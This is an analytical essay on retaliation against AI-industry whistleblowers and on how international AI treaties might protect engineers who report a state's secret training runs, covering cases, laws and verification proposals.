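In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in a California court. He says it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. A Russian report, Ferra.ru's *Инженера компании Маска уволили за предупреждение о риске ИИ* (2026), adds that his direct manager had refused to install the safeguards he proposed. Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to top management. Ferra.ru found no comment from the company, so only Kim's side is available.

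If Kim is right about the timing, the dismissal punished earlier reports and prevented another. Near and Miceli's theory allows for this, because leaders who don't want to hear a complaint gain more by acting before it reaches people who might agree with it. But timing alone may not be enough to win in court. The Michigan clinic worker in Modesitt's study relied on timing alone and lost.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the company's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. Almost nobody outside the company could rule out retaliation, but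 Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody could prove it either.

### An anonymous account from Huawei

In July 2025 a self-described employee of the Chinese technology company Huawei posted a long account of its Pangu AI models on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), the author alleged that one Huawei team had repeatedly taken models trained by competitors, first Alibaba's Qwen and then DeepSeek's, and presented them as its own work. The team had allegedly also tried to remove traces of Qwen, for example by training the copy on low-quality data.

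The first allegation had some independent support. A research group called HonestAGI had compared the internal parameters of one Pangu model with those of a Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.927. Correlations between similar models usually don't exceed 0.7. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and called this common practice.

The author wished Huawei well. Another team had struggled to train large models from scratch on the company's own chips, and the author was proud of that work and hoped the chips would one day match those of the American firm Nvidia. In Kundro and Rothbard's experiments, people retaliated less when an objector presented the complaint as concern for the company. The Huawei author apparently didn't count on such leniency and stayed anonymous.

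The case is hard to use as evidence about China because the author was anonymous. Huawei could not have punished the author without identifying them, and if it did identify them, outsiders may never learn what happened. The author also accused a company of copying other companies' models, whereas someone who accused the Chinese state of breaking a treaty would be challenging a far more powerful wrongdoer. Even a mild response from Huawei would therefore be little evidence of how that person would be treated.

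### OpenAI in 2024

Before the dismissals of October 2026, OpenAI had used lifelong agreements not to disparage the company to discourage criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign one and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity that he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later dropped the agreements.

Employees faced these terms on leaving whether or not they had reported anything, so the terms weren't retaliation in the usual sense. They resemble the successful threats in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, which deter people from reporting and so never have to be carried out. A study that counts victims of retaliation would miss them.

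In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC, alleging that their agreements required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. The complaint was unresolved a year later, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). By then, OpenAI had stated that it didn't prohibit disclosures to law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues doubted that this statement amounted to a promise not to punish employees, and it didn't appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

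Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 more closely resembles those of 2026. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. According to thezvi, OpenAI did tell him exactly which action he was fired for.

Publicity helped Kokotajlo more than it has helped the three researchers so far. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a contract term that affected everyone who left, and could do so without admitting that it had wronged any particular person. In 2026 it said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, such as keeping models easy to monitor, but stood by firing them. To reinstate them, it would have to concede that the investigation was wrong.

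### What employees fear

Hardly any survey evidence exists on retaliation at AI companies. Wilson and colleagues quote three answers from an anonymous survey of AI employees by OAISIS/Third Opinion, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, but don't say how many people answered or how the question was worded. The answers can therefore illustrate what some employees fear, but they can't show how common the fear is.

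One of the three expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". This fits the American federal surveys, in which shunning and poor appraisals were far more common than dismissal. The second knew of no government channel and thought using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. The third thought an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

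These answers concern feared retaliation, not retaliation that anyone experienced. The same is true of what the three OpenAI researchers have reported since they left. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest, and people who contact a fired colleague are probably more worried than average. But these colleagues' fear could reduce reporting even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is entirely true, since they can't check it.

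A useful survey would ask a random sample of current and former employees whether they had seen a serious risk, whom they told and what happened next. It would need to separate people who raised concerns as part of their job from those who went beyond their duties. Safety researchers, like auditors, are supposed to find problems, and most of their reports may cause no trouble.

### Which reports the law protects

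The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Those in private companies can use Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank if they can present their concern as a securities offense, which is why the 2024 complaint went to the SEC. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and many AI risks aren't illegal. New York's law also protects reports of serious dangers to public health or safety.

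California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower in some ways. It protects reports of a danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The employee must work on assessing or managing serious safety risks, and must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. The law doesn't protect reports to outside groups such as METR, so it doesn't seem to cover Balesni's and Korbak's contacts with Greenblatt, though it might cover their internal warnings. Kim lost his job before the law took effect.

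The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. They can report inside the company, to national authorities or to EU bodies, and can go public in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have failed to act.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give federal protection to current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons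 had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so Grassley's would have to be reintroduced. At the state level, a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate after the White House objected to it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

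None of these measures would let an engineer give classified information to a foreign or international body:

- **SB 53:** The permitted recipients outside the company are all American authorities, and a state law can't override federal secrecy law.
- **EU rules:** The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. EU bodies can receive reports, which makes this the only one of the three with recipients above the level of a single state, but a worldwide treaty body wouldn't be among them.
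- **AI Whistleblower Protection Act:** It would protect reports made internally or to the American government. It limits what an employer can do and would offer no defense to a criminal charge for disclosing secrets. One of the dangers it encourages people to report is that foreigners might acquire American AI technology, so Congress would be unlikely to read it as permission to tell foreigners about a secret program.

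Disclosing even unclassified details could put an employee at legal risk. Wilson and colleagues explain that American trade-secret law exempts whistleblowers who confide in a lawyer or in federal, state or local officials. The exemption would not cover an engineer who sent the same information to a treaty body.

### What the cases can show about the three claims

The AI cases can't be used to test whether powerful wrongdoers are more dangerous to accuse, because the employees who lost their jobs had all challenged decisions by managers or executives. A test would need cases in which AI employees reported a junior colleague, and those don't make the news. The AI cases can't be used to test the claim about sanctioned wrongdoing either, because leaders approve a model's design and a product's launch date. It's also debatable whether a risky but legal design is wrongdoing, which makes it easier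 for leaders to regard the critic as disloyal or mistaken.

The cases vary in who received the report. Kim and the safety executive seem to have raised their concerns only internally, while Aschenbrenner and the three researchers had also been in contact with outsiders. All of them lost their jobs, so keeping a concern inside the company doesn't guarantee safety. But the cases can't show which route is riskier, because nobody knows how many employees used each route and stayed employed. Kohn and colleagues' court records have the same limitation.

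Contact with outsiders may still matter because it gives the employer a reason to punish the employee. OpenAI had to find a separate fault in the safety executive, which she disputes. With Aschenbrenner, Balesni and Korbak, the outside contact was part of the alleged offense. Confidentiality rules let a company punish an external report without having to say whether the report was true. Prosecutors in secrecy trials have a similar advantage, though a company can only dismiss people or sue them.

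Some companies are now giving outsiders official access, which could make the boundary clearer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR's staff would have much the same access to its systems as employees, and told its own employees to share information with them. It made an exception for model architectures, which OpenAI's researchers had wanted outsiders to scrutinize more.

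## What the evidence implies for an insider reporting a state's AI treaty breach

No international agreement that limits AI development is in force, so nobody has reported a breach of one, and any forecast about an engineer who exposes a secret state AI project is an extrapolation. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the Council of Europe's convention on AI the first binding international AI treaty, but it deals with other matters. Its principles include privacy, transparency and non-discrimination, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

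### What treaty proposals expect of insiders

People who design AI treaties expect a lot from such engineers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers among ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centers. It groups whistleblowers with satellite images and financial intelligence, as sources that other states can use without the suspected state's permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on AI research and ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects.

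Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer the most detailed provisions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development, though they accept that the political will for this doesn't yet exist. The draft promises "protections, incentives, and assistance" to anyone who gives credible information about a breach in good faith, including contractors, officials and suppliers. States would have to:

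- "prohibit and prevent retaliation" against whistleblowers, their relatives and close associates, including dismissal, criminal charges, imprisonment and restriction of movement
- treat any confidentiality agreement that blocks such a report as "void and unenforceable"
- protect the whistleblower's identity and disclose it "only when strictly necessary"
- offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, with travel documents and help with safe transit.

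Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provision protecting informants from their own governments.

The drawback is that the state responsible for preventing retaliation may be the one that broke the agreement. A government that has secretly trained a forbidden model has shown that it will break the agreement when it wants something enough. The threat of being found in violation again for jailing the engineer who revealed the model may not do much more to deter it.

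### Three engineers

People who report a forbidden training run can face very different dangers. Take three engineers:

- Engineer A works for an AI company whose contractor has used the company's chips for an unauthorized training run. She tells the national regulator, which wants to know.
- Engineer B works for a similar company, but its leaders approved the run. She tells the same regulator.
- Engineer C works in a government laboratory, where the state has ordered a run that breaks the treaty. She tells the treaty body.

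The table ranks them on five factors, from 1 (safest) to 3 (most dangerous).

| | Engineer A | Engineer B | Engineer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer's power | 1: a contractor the company can replace | 2: leaders who control her job | 3: a state that controls the police and the borders |
| Approval from above | 1: none | 2: the company's leaders | 3: the government |
| Channel | 1 (tied): national regulator | 1 (tied): national regulator | 3: international body, and the report may be a crime |
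| Identifiability | 2: few people check the contractor's work | 1: hundreds of people may know about the run | 3: a small team with security clearance |
| Available protector | 1: regulator, courts and probably her employer | 2: regulator and courts | 3: a treaty body without police, and foreign states if she can reach them |

Nobody knows how much each factor matters, so adding up the ranks would be meaningless. But Engineer C comes last on all five, so she would rank last however the factors were weighted. If her state finds out what she did, she can expect the most severe retaliation.

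Whether A is safer than B is less obvious, because B may be harder to identify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the people whom developers had publicly credited with work on well-known AI models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. An engineer among hundreds is harder to single out, although B would lose most of that protection if her evidence were a memo that only five executives had seen. A may be the only person who checks the contractor's chip use, which would make her easy to identify, but her employer has little reason to punish her because it can hire another contractor. In the American company survey, reporting top management was about twice as risky as reporting a non-manager, so A is probably still safer than B.

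If a state wrote the treaty's limits into its own law, A and B would each be reporting an offense, so even whistleblower protections that cover only reports of illegal conduct would apply to them. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that AI whistleblower laws explicitly protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be violations of state or federal law. B might still struggle to prove that her report caused her dismissal, as most of the employees in Modesitt's court cases did.

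Engineer C differs from B in several ways, and changing one at a time helps show which matter most. Suppose B had gone to the treaty body instead of the regulator. Her company might sue her for disclosing trade secrets, but a government that wanted to comply with the treaty would have little reason to jail her. Now suppose C's laboratory had started the run without the government's knowledge. The government might well thank her, even though she had gone to an international body. This suggests that whether the state approved the breach matters more than where the insider reports it. Historical evidence can't confirm this, because the people who exposed secret weapons programs all exposed programs their governments had approved, and all went outside the government to do it.

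One of Scher's proposals is that world leaders publicly declare that working on a covert AI project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders, and encourage people to report it. His precedent is a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration would help insiders in a laboratory that had acted without the government's approval. But a leader who had ordered a covert project could make the same declaration without meaning it, and Engineer C could then, at most, quote it in her defense.

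### Which workplace findings carry over

The finding that powerful wrongdoers are more dangerous to accuse should also apply to states, and the effect is likely to be larger. A director can usually do no worse than end an insider's career, whereas a state can also imprison her or stop her from leaving the country. Surveys of current employees don't measure imprisonment, so they provide no estimate of how likely it is.

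Workplace surveys provide little direct evidence about wrongdoing that leaders approved, but the theory should apply even more strongly to a state. If B's chief executive approved the wrongdoing, B can still turn to a regulator and a court that he doesn't control, but the regulator and prosecutor C would turn to may answer to the government she is accusing.

The finding that frequent wrongdoing is more dangerous to report may not apply to treaty breaches at all. In Near and Miceli's theory, retaliation depends on how much the organization needs the wrongdoing, and frequency only roughly indicates this need. A state might care more about a single secret training run that promised a military advantage than about a hundred late declarations to the treaty body.

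The workplace evidence on external reports offers Engineer C only limited reassurance. Much of the retaliation seems to have come before the external report, but if everyone above her is involved in the breach, the treaty body may be the first place she can usefully report it, and the state may punish her for that report. Reporting internally first could also make her the obvious suspect if information later leaked.

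Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample of 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half made their first report to an outsider, and over 80% made their last report to one. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range reflects cases with missing information). Four received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies, so threats of violence don't come only from states. Beri and Baker warn that their sample favors famous cases and successful reports, so these rates can't be applied to Engineer C.

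Being identifiable should matter even more for C than for a workplace whistleblower, because a security service that answers to no court might act on a weak suspicion. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state could silence people by making them believe it would retaliate against all potential whistleblowers. If it did retaliate against all of them, hiding who made the report would not protect anyone.

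Support from managers and colleagues is one of the most consistent predictors in the American federal surveys, but it would probably help C less. A sympathetic supervisor can't call off a security investigation, and colleagues who defend C may become suspects themselves. The state may also have chosen the whole team for loyalty.

The workplace evidence is mixed on whether being hard to replace protects a whistleblower. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems, so a state might want to keep C at work rather than imprison her. But unlike an employer, it could take away her passport and make her stay. Her skills will also become less scarce if AI systems take over more of the research.

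### Why a state might hold back

A state's retaliation may be more severe than an employer's without being more likely. The state might never learn who made the report. If it does, prosecuting C would help confirm the breach, as the German foreign ministry feared in 1929. Companies have a similar reason to settle with whistleblowers quietly, but a state whose breach of an AI treaty is confirmed risks sanctions or a renewed arms race.

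This restraint would be strongest while other states only suspected a breach. Once inspectors had found the secret data center, the state would have less to lose by putting C on trial and more reason to frighten the rest of her team.

Restraint also applies mainly to public punishment. The state could withdraw C's security clearance, move her to a remote site or charge her with something unrelated, such as tax fraud. Outsiders would then have to judge whether the charge was a pretext, as with the disputed dismissals at AI companies, but with much less information. The state's fear of confirming a breach may therefore stop it from trying her for the disclosure more often than it stops it from harming her in other ways.

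### Asylum and relocation of the family

The historical cases support asylum more than any other proposed protection. The people who stayed out of reach of the state they had exposed avoided prison, while Kamel went home and died. Cold War governments often granted asylum to people with sensitive knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

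An AI whistleblower might not qualify for asylum under existing rules. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think it may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to make sure it covers AI whistleblowers. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States could give them S visas, which it grants to informants.

But C has to leave her country before asylum can help her. Governments often restrict foreign travel by people who know secrets, and a request to travel soon after a leak would look suspicious. The travel documents in the draft don't help, because the state in breach controls its own border guards. Leaving also identifies her. Doing so before the inspectors arrive warns the state and may give it time to move the chips, but if she waits until they have finished, she may no longer be able to leave.

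Proposals to protect families face the same difficulty, and it grows with the number of people who have to leave. Scher and colleagues would extend asylum to the whistleblower's family, and Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary for the whole family in a third state allied with neither side. Either offer could remove the state's hold over someone whose partner and children can leave with her. But an engineer with elderly parents and two married brothers can't easily bring everyone, and six relatives booking trips in the same week will attract attention. The draft forbids retaliation against those who stay behind, but only their own government could enforce this.

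### Payment

Payment could attract more reports in some cases. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects through their information, and Scher says it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He and several others want to copy this program for AI. It would suit Engineer B well, because the regulator could fine her company and pay her a share. Engineer A could also benefit if the contractor had money.

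A state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine that C could take a share of, so the other members would need to pay her from a fund. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone independently confirms an allegation, to discourage false reports. This is sensible, but C would get nothing if her state hid the evidence well enough, even though she had told the truth.

Money can replace a lost salary or pay for a lawyer, but it doesn't shorten a prison sentence. A reward may also make the accusation of treason more believable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that others may see rewards as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries", and their draft doesn't offer any. Beri and Baker found that money played a part in 27% of their cases, although rewards were rarely available. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, so many insiders might need protection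 more than a reward.

### Confidential channels

A confidential channel works best for someone whose employer isn't watching her closely. Engineer B could use a private phone and a browser that hides her location. Baker and colleagues explain that the usual tools for secure communication don't protect people under video surveillance or people whose computers have been tampered with. A state could also block or alter C's messages before they reach the treaty body.

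How the treaty body handles the report afterwards matters just as much, and the draft contradicts itself on this. One paragraph requires the treaty body to protect the whistleblower's identity, but another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If C worked on a secret American project, the treaty body would have to send her report to the American government. An exception for anything that could identify a source would fix most of this problem. Without one, C's only protection would be to report anonymously, and details that only a few people knew could still identify her.

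The draft would also have states set up domestic reporting channels connected to the treaty body's system. A and B could use these safely enough, but C would be reporting her government through a channel it runs.

Interviews have a similar flaw. The draft would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers in areas close to the forbidden work, and would let a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. An observer from that state might stop foreign interviewers from asking for trade secrets, but would also hear anything C said about the breach.

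### Routine visits that hide the source

Baker and colleagues propose a better way to hide the source. A state would regularly send many of its AI staff to a building that the treaty body had secured, and each would talk to an inspector in private for the same length of time. Neither the visit nor its length would then reveal anything about the visitor. The proposal follows the same logic as the random inspections in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

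Harack and colleagues describe a version in which a large group of employees enter answers into a digital system over many days, and the two sides see only anonymous results at the end. If 200 engineers were asked whether they knew of a forbidden training run and three said yes, the state would learn that some of them had reported one, but not which ones.

The treaty body could add the method from the Bangladeshi garment factories to protect engineers if their individual answers leaked. A computer would pick exactly 40 of the 200 engineers at random and record a yes for each of them, whatever they had said. If nobody knew of a forbidden run, the total would be 40. If three engineers knew of one and said so, the total would exceed 40 unless the computer happened to pick all three, a chance of less than 1%. A leaked yes would prove very little, because only about 7% of the recorded yes answers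 would come from engineers who had actually answered yes.

One false yes would also push the total above 40. A state could therefore tell a few loyal employees to say yes every time, until the treaty body stopped taking the result seriously.

The more basic problem is that C may not be among the 200. A state can leave the staff of a covert project off its list or send only people it trusts. Baker and colleagues answer that the treaty body could look for missing people through their publications and social media, and that any impostor could reveal the deception. These checks should work fairly well for established researchers, but less well for a recent graduate who had never published.

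The treaty body also has to act on what it learns without exposing the source. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it needs credible information before it can make a "challenge inspection", a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. It couldn't use purely random challenge inspections as cover, so the state would know from an inspection that the body had received information. C would be best protected if that information could plausibly have come from elsewhere, such as satellite images, electricity records or an intercepted phone call. Leaving out details that only an insider could know would make her safer, but it would also make the site harder for inspectors to find.

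Each inspection would also need the consensus of the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could presumably block an inspection on its own territory, and C would then have taken the risk for nothing. Article X of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a majority of the council.

### Small teams and people at the edges

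Team size affects almost all of these protections. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy and a small organization as the obvious ways for a state to guard against whistleblowers. If only 12 people knew about a training run, investigators could question all of them in a day and search their phones. They could also use lie detectors, which the CIA and the National Security Agency use to screen their staff. Scher notes that scientists haven't shown these tests to be reliable, so an innocent colleague might fail one and take the blame.

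Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over some of the engineering, which would make the teams even smaller and leave fewer people who could report a breach. They suggest that states could require developers to train these systems to report violations and refuse to help with them. A state could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would know about the breach.

The safest sources may be people at the edges of a project. A large secret data center needs builders, electricians, security guards, chip suppliers and accountants, all of whom Baker and colleagues list as people who might notice something. An electrician may know only that a warehouse uses as much power as a small town. But she is probably one of many who know it, she may be able to travel freely, and she can report it without revealing any technical secrets. The treaty body could combine several such reports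 with satellite images and might not need Engineer C's report.

This won't work for breaches that leave few physical traces. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two well-known AI models took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Secret research on that scale fits in an ordinary office and needs no unusual amount of electricity. The researchers may be the only people who know about it, and they are also the easiest to identify.

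### Open states

A program for whistleblowers who report on a state may be easy to set up and still fail to protect the people who need it most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of whistleblower programs as high and estimates that states could have them ready in less than a year. Harack and colleagues are much more pessimistic about how well the programs would work. They assume that the programs can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

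Harack and colleagues' distinction depends on the project as well as the country. A secret laboratory in a democracy is still a closed setting, where C would have signed the same kind of secrecy agreement as anywhere else. Vanunu received his long prison sentence in a democracy.

Still, an open state would give C advantages she wouldn't have elsewhere. She could talk to a lawyer before reporting anything. Newspapers and opposition politicians could take up her case, and a court might limit her sentence. She could probably also leave the country more easily. If her state had made the treaty's protections part of national law, she could ask an independent judge to apply them against the government. Legal protection therefore helps most in an open state, provided it overrides secrecy law.

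Asylum may be harder to arrange for someone from an open state. An American engineer who fled to a close ally might face extradition, and one who fled to China would look like a spy. Harack and colleagues suggest sanctuary in an unaligned country, which makes sense for such an engineer, but that country would need to resist American pressure for many years.

### Authoritarian states

In an authoritarian state, C couldn't count on a court to enforce a treaty against the government, so most of the draft's legal protections would do little for her at home. The government may control who leaves, read private messages and punish relatives without having to explain itself. Her best chance would be to leave the country before anyone suspected her, as Pasechnik did on his first trip abroad.

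A treaty could create more of these opportunities by requiring routine interviews to take place at a neutral site outside the country. The state would probably respond by sending its most loyal staff, or by keeping their families at home. The interviews would still have some value, because if the state refused to send particular researchers, the treaty body would learn whom the state didn't trust.

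Foreign governments can sometimes restrain an authoritarian state if it needs something from them. Mirzayanov's prosecution collapsed when Russia wanted American goodwill. A state that depended on an AI treaty for access to chips might be similarly reluctant to harm a known whistleblower. But other governments could use this leverage only if they knew something had happened to her. *Article IX*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let the treaty body monitor the jobs and whereabouts of researchers with relevant experience in order to catch forbidden research. The same records could show that a researcher had suddenly lost her job or disappeared, though they wouldn't help someone whom the state had never declared.

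*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups but gives them a low rating against states, because a program run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another state's operations abroad. A treaty body could receive reports from more countries, but it would have no more power than a foreign program to protect people inside those countries.

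If insiders in open states can report more safely, a treaty that relied heavily on whistleblowers would tend to expose breaches by open states more often than those by authoritarian ones. Open states might then refuse to sign, or insist on checks that don't depend on insiders coming forward. Baker and colleagues describe some such checks, including security features in AI chips and sensors that measure a data center's power use, but the technology isn't ready yet.
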